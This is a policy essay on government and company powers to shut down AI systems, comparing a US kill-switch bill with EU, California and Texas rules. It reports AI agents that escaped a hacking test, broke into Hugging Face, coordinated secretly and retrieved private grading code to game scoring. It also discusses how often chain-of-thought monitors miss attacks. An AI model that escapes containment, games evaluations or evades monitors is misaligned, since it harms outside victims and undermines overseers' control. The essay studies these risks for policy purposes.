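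The sponsors describe a broader power than the bill's text provides. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes it as covering any system that "can cause catastrophic harm", and mentions both the June order against Anthropic and a break-in by OpenAI's models in July. But the bill would not have authorised the June order. Officials feared that people would use Fable to attack computers, and nobody alleged that Fable had hidden anything, resisted a shutdown or pursued a goal of its own. Misuse by a customer could count as a covered incident only after it had killed at least ten people or done at least $100 million of damage, so the risk of misuse alone would not be enough.

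The bill would also leave the export rules unchanged, so a future commerce secretary could send the same letter. The 2010 internet bill had a similar weakness, since it offered the president a narrower power without removing the broader one.

Requiring an incident before a shutdown gives a court something definite to examine and stops an official from closing a company's main product because of a rumour. Hesse lost its reactor case partly because it had not shown that anything was wrong at Biblis. But some grid operators can act before an incident. ERCOT cuts customers off when its reserves fall below a set level, before the grid fails, and PG&E switches off lines because of a forecast.

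The trigger is very broad in one respect, because concealing any action from any monitoring mechanism would count, even if the action was trivial. A model that falsely reported running a test might qualify. The secretary's response would have to be proportionate, which should rule out a shutdown in such a case, but a determined secretary would seldom have to wait long for an incident of some kind. Requiring an incident would therefore restrain an official mainly when misuse has not yet done great harm, or when tests reveal a danger before the model has done anything in ordinary use.

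### The order and the appeal

Before issuing an order, the secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. Congress would get a report, though the bill sets no deadline.

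The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Only the company could use these routes, so a customer such as Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June order, would need another legal basis.

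This is a large improvement on the June procedure, in which Anthropic had no ordinary way to challenge the decision in court. But the bill sets no expiry date for an order and no standard that a repaired system would have to meet for the order to be lifted. The 2010 ash closure had the same defect.

A company that ignored an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. The secretary could impose either fine only after notice and a chance for a hearing. A company with $30 billion of annual revenue takes in about $82 million a day, so it could afford to pay and keep running. The secretary could also ask the Attorney General to go to court. A judge's order would probably put more pressure on the company than the fine, because defying it risks being held in contempt.

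### Agents that left their test

While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The company said its evaluation "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. Faisal (2026) explains in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that the models exploited flaws in a test environment designed to keep them off the internet, then entered Hugging Face through a flaw that nobody had yet patched.

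METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored.

OpenAI did not intend the agents to do that, so their conduct meets the bill's definition of a loss of control. But the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system, or getting it to misbehave, to find its weaknesses. The bill defines it as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents' environment was no longer controlled once they had reached Hugging Face. The victim had not agreed to take part in a test either.

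OpenAI could argue that "other structured testing" is undefined and need not be controlled. The agents were still working on the task set by the evaluation, which had not ended. I think the break-in should count as outside the test, because otherwise the exclusion would protect real attacks on companies. A court might disagree, and an official who had to decide within hours could not be sure.

Even on my reading, the bill would not cover related behaviour. *AI #195* (thezvi, November 2026) quotes an OpenAI account of five agents that, on 19 July, ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. The exclusion would probably apply because this happened inside the company running the tests, even though it is an obvious warning about whether OpenAI could control its agents.

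The revenue test could also have kept the bill from applying. Neither model could have earned $500 million in 2025, because OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to its first customers in late June 2026 and had not released the other model. The bill would have applied only if CISA treated OpenAI's models as a single system.

The dates help explain the mismatch. The text on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. The sponsors kept the exclusion when they introduced the bill on 23 July (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

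Congress would still need some exclusion for tests. Developers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour to learn how to prevent it, and if each discovery could bring a federal order, they would have a reason to test less thoroughly. A narrower exclusion would cover only behaviour that stays within the test environment, and would end once an agent reaches a computer whose owner has not agreed to take part.

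### A bill still in committee

H.R. 9917 was in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post on 18 November (Broadband Breakfast), wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. If it does not pass by early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. President Trump would still have to sign it, or Congress would have to override his veto. Before the midterm elections, he said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

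In September, one senator's objection was enough to stop a milder bill from taking a quicker route through the Senate. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had asked for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch but leave the decision to use it with the company. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he asked whether doctors would have to "build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis". Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, but Kennedy thought another study would only cause delay.

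H.R. 9917 partly addresses Paul's concern, because its thresholds would exclude most medical software companies. Their products could still stop working, though, because an order against the developer of a large hosted model would also disable any prescription checker that relies on that model.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made a different objection. Giella quotes him as saying that there are not yet AI systems that "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down", and that policymakers should require monitoring instead. The July agents did get into other people's computers, but there is no report that they prevented OpenAI from stopping them. Gates may be right that monitoring is more urgent, but a company that discovers a dangerous agent also has to be able to stop it.

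The sponsors cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. This is weaker support for the bill than it sounds, because the question was whether companies should have that capability. Many people who want them to have it may not want the Department of Homeland Security to decide when to use it.

### Europe's power to withdraw a model

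The European Union already has a kind of shutdown power. Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

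The Commission may ask for a withdrawal "where necessary and appropriate", so it could in principle act on a test result or evidence of misuse without waiting for an incident. A finding like Amazon's, which showed a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, could be enough for the Commission to act, but not for the secretary under the American bill.

The Commission expects to move slowly. Its AI Office can demand documents, then examine the model, then ask for changes. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with companies the "first tool of choice". A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding instead of taking further action. This resembles how Anthropic got Fable back, except that the terms would be part of a formal decision. Christoph wrote in May that the unit overseeing the riskiest models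 was small, and cited a recommendation that it have at least 160 staff by 2030.

The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, publicly raised the possibility of a recall. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that this was the first time the Commission had mentioned a recall in connection with actual incidents.

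In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a report that the questions concerned the Hugging Face break-in and a case in which an Anthropic model got into three outside organisations. The documents the companies had volunteered did not satisfy the AI Office. Faisal cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the first formal cases could open that month or in January. Those cases could end in fines, but the Commission has so far shown no sign of planning to withdraw a model.

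Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, which creates a similar problem to the exclusion in H.R. 9917. The Commission could reply that duties apply to the riskiest models throughout their development, and that GPT-5.6 Sol already had customers.

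It is also unclear how fast the Commission could act in an emergency. Its draft procedural rules provided for interim measures in urgent cases, according to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*. Even a quick withdrawal would apply only to the European market. An American company could block European customers and keep running the model elsewhere, and an agent in an American data centre could still reach a European server.

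### California's vetoed bill

California came close to requiring a shutdown capability in 2024. Senate Bill 1047, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Before training began, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". It would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

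SB 1047 gave no official the power to order a shutdown, though the state's attorney general could have asked a court to intervene. It went further than H.R. 9917 by also covering companies that rent out large computing clusters. These companies would have needed the ability to shut off the computers a customer was using to train or run a covered model, which could matter if the developer refused to act or had lost control of a copy of the model.

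Developers of open-weight models objected that they could not shut down copies on other people's machines. Legislators narrowed the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, which made the duty possible to obey but left the other copies running.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law limited to the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The objection also applies to H.R. 9917, which has the same $100 million threshold. CISA's yearly updates would partly remedy this, because the agency would have to consider what a system can do as well as what it cost. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but does not require a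 shutdown capability.

### Why Texas could pass a cut-off for data centres

Texas has enacted a power to switch off data centres, for reasons unrelated to the dangers of AI. Under Senate Bill 6, a state law of June 2025, electricity users of 75 megawatts or more that connect after the end of 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut them off during load shedding. In an emergency, ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, can also tell large users with backup generators to switch to them or reduce their consumption. The law exempts some critical industrial sites and gas facilities.

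Disconnecting a 75-megawatt data centre frees enough power for 37,500 homes using two kilowatts each, which can keep a small city's heating on. Legislators who remembered how the utilities ran out of circuits to rotate in 2021 therefore had reason to add large new users to the list of customers that could be disconnected.

They also did not have to agree about AI. Control-room engineers can see a shortage of electricity on their screens, and they already had the authority to cut people off. The law covers factories and cryptocurrency mines on the same terms, so no company could complain that officials had singled out its product. Developers know the condition before they build, and can buy generators or go to another state. The owner of an AI model that is already running would have none of these choices when ordered to shut it down.

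I suspect the modest burden mattered at least as much as the justification. A data centre may lose grid power for a few hours in a rare emergency, and its generators can keep it running. SB 6 would therefore be a poor way to shut down AI, since cutting the grid supply might not stop the computers, and the company could move the model's work to another state. An official who used the law against a dangerous model while the grid had plenty of power would also be acting outside its purpose, as the German government did with a clause about defective reactors.

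| Measure | Who can order a stop | What has to happen first | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident outside testing | In a House committee |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission, for the EU market | The measure must be necessary and appropriate | In force; no known withdrawal |
| California SB 1047 | The company, or a court | No fixed trigger for a shutdown | Vetoed in 2024 |
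| Texas SB 6 | ERCOT, through the utilities | An electricity emergency | Law since 2025 |

### What companies can do without an order

A company can usually stop its own model faster than any government can, because it sees the evidence first, but noticing the danger in time is harder than stopping the model.

OpenAI changed its procedures after the break-in. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a monitor that reads the agents' chain of thought (the written reasoning they produce as they work) and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

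OpenAI's 30-minute rule pauses the agents if a discussion goes on too long, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to keep them running. On the morning of 11 September, by contrast, the ground stop required an order, which the Command Center gave while FAA executives were still discussing it. OpenAI said its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company designed the monitor after it knew what the agents had done, and the next failure may look different.

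A fully automatic stop would resemble the relays on the Texas grid. But a relay measures one physical quantity, and engineers know what a frequency of 59.3 hertz means, whereas a monitor for AI agents has to interpret text, which may not reveal what an agent is doing. If the monitor raises too many false alarms, staff may start to dismiss them, as they did at the DuPont plant in La Porte.

Anthropic has published figures on how much its monitoring misses. For Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, it tested 40 simulated attacks ten times each. The monitor caught eight every time, twelve some of the time and the other twenty never. Anthropic designed the attacks to be hard to spot, so the share it catches in ordinary use would differ, and newer monitors may do better. Axios reports that METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new weaknesses, some of which the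 company has since fixed.

Other tools cut off what an agent needs to act. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, one agent or a customer's whole account, and blocks the agent's passwords. The switch only works for access that the software has on record, so an agent that has stolen a password elsewhere can keep using it.

Stopping a model that customers use is different from postponing the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller experiments and Anthropic's existing services continued. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse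 improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new model for research on AI capabilities.

The delay required no government power and disrupted no customers, so it was much easier than the June shutdown. It may also achieve much less. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This forecast comes from a model of AI progress and leaves out any repairs Anthropic's engineers make during the six weeks. If they fix a serious weakness, the delay will have been useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon.

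### Copies, borders and unknown culprits

A developer can disable an ordinary hosted model even though large AI systems run on many computers and so have, as Axios points out, "no single plug to pull". Anthropic disabled Fable within hours because customers reached it through services that the company controlled, wherever the machines were. The number of data centres becomes a serious problem when a copy is running outside the developer's control, for example because a thief or the model itself has moved the weights. Investigators would then have to find each computer and persuade or compel its owner to switch it off.

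Controls built into chips could help authorities shut down AI systems. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed that advanced AI chips run only with a valid licence, so that an authority could disable them remotely by refusing to renew the licence. The countries with access to the chips would have to agree to the scheme, and the controls would have to withstand determined attempts to break them. The scheme would also give whoever controlled the licences great power over computing in general, which would raise the same objections as the internet kill switch.

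H.R. 9917 would do little about open-weight models. CISA would have to consider how a developer distributes its weights, but a developer cannot stop other people from running a model on their own computers. The bill's reach over foreign systems would also be limited. An American order could bind a foreign company that sells in the United States, and might make it withdraw from that market, but it would not stop the company from running the same model at home.

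An official also has to know which system is responsible. Hugging Face reported the July attack about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were behind it, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. OpenAI may have known earlier, but if the Department of Homeland Security had wanted to stop the attacker when the attack became public, it might not have known which company to call. The bill's 15-day deadline for reports is too long to help in a case like this.

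RAND, an American research institute, ran an exercise in which players acted as senior US officials during a wave of cyberattacks. At first they could not tell whether a hostile government or an out-of-control AI system was responsible, and the right response depended on which it was. Threatening a foreign government is useless if no government is involved, and may be dangerous if that government's help is needed to find the computers running the AI. The exercise shows how much a shutdown plan depends on information that may be missing on the first day, though it can't show how real officials would behave.

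A separate RAND study examined how governments could try to stop an AI system that had spread worldwide beyond anyone's control. The options included shutting down the global internet, destroying electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions, and releasing specialised AI programs to hunt the system or compete with it for computers. RAND found that each option could do great damage and still fail.

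By the simplest estimate, Iran's internet blackout cost about $41 million a day in an economy that produces roughly 0.3 percent of the world's output. At the same rate, a global internet shutdown would cost more than $10 billion a day. The true figure would be much higher, because Iran kept its domestic network running and many countries depend more on the internet than Iran does. A shutdown would also cut off the engineers trying to solve the problem, and it would not stop a copy of the model already running on a machine with its own power.

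### Falling back on an older model

The easiest way to limit the harm from a shutdown is to give people something else to use. In June many of Fable's users went back to Opus 4.8, and H.R. 9917 requires CISA to consider a move to an earlier version, among other measures. The bill's phrase "deployment-corrections framework" echoes *Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 paper by O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which proposed a range of restrictions between doing nothing and a full shutdown.

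Hosted AI has an advantage over a power grid because the chips that ran a stopped model can run an older one, whereas ERCOT has less electricity to share when it loses a power station. The company has to keep the old model's weights and the software that goes with them, and be able to load both quickly. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly, but customers can't switch within an hour to a model whose weights are only in storage.

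Customers also have work to do. Software built around a new model may depend on that model's ability to handle long tasks or use particular tools, and an older model may fail at these without any obvious error. A bank that has let agents take over a process may no longer have enough staff who can do it by hand. Such dependence was slight in June but would be much greater once a model had been in use for a year.

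An older model is a safe fallback only if it lacks the fault that caused the shutdown. A less capable model is probably safer if the danger is an exceptional ability to hack, but going back a version may make little difference if a method for getting past safeguards works on several models. Mythos 5 could not have served as a fallback for Fable 5, because they shared an underlying model. After a loss of control, engineers would also have to check that agents had not altered the older model or the software around it, which requires having kept a copy that agents could not reach.

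Defenders are also worse off with an older model, because it finds fewer of the flaws in their own software. A list of approved users, like Lutnick's for Mythos, can keep the strongest model available for that work while everyone else uses the older one. Whoever draws up the list then decides which hospitals, banks and countries get the better protection.

A company could test its fallback by moving some customers to the older model for an hour at an announced time, much as P&O Australia rehearsed the new year. The company would learn which services failed and how long the change took, and it could still switch back to the newer model.
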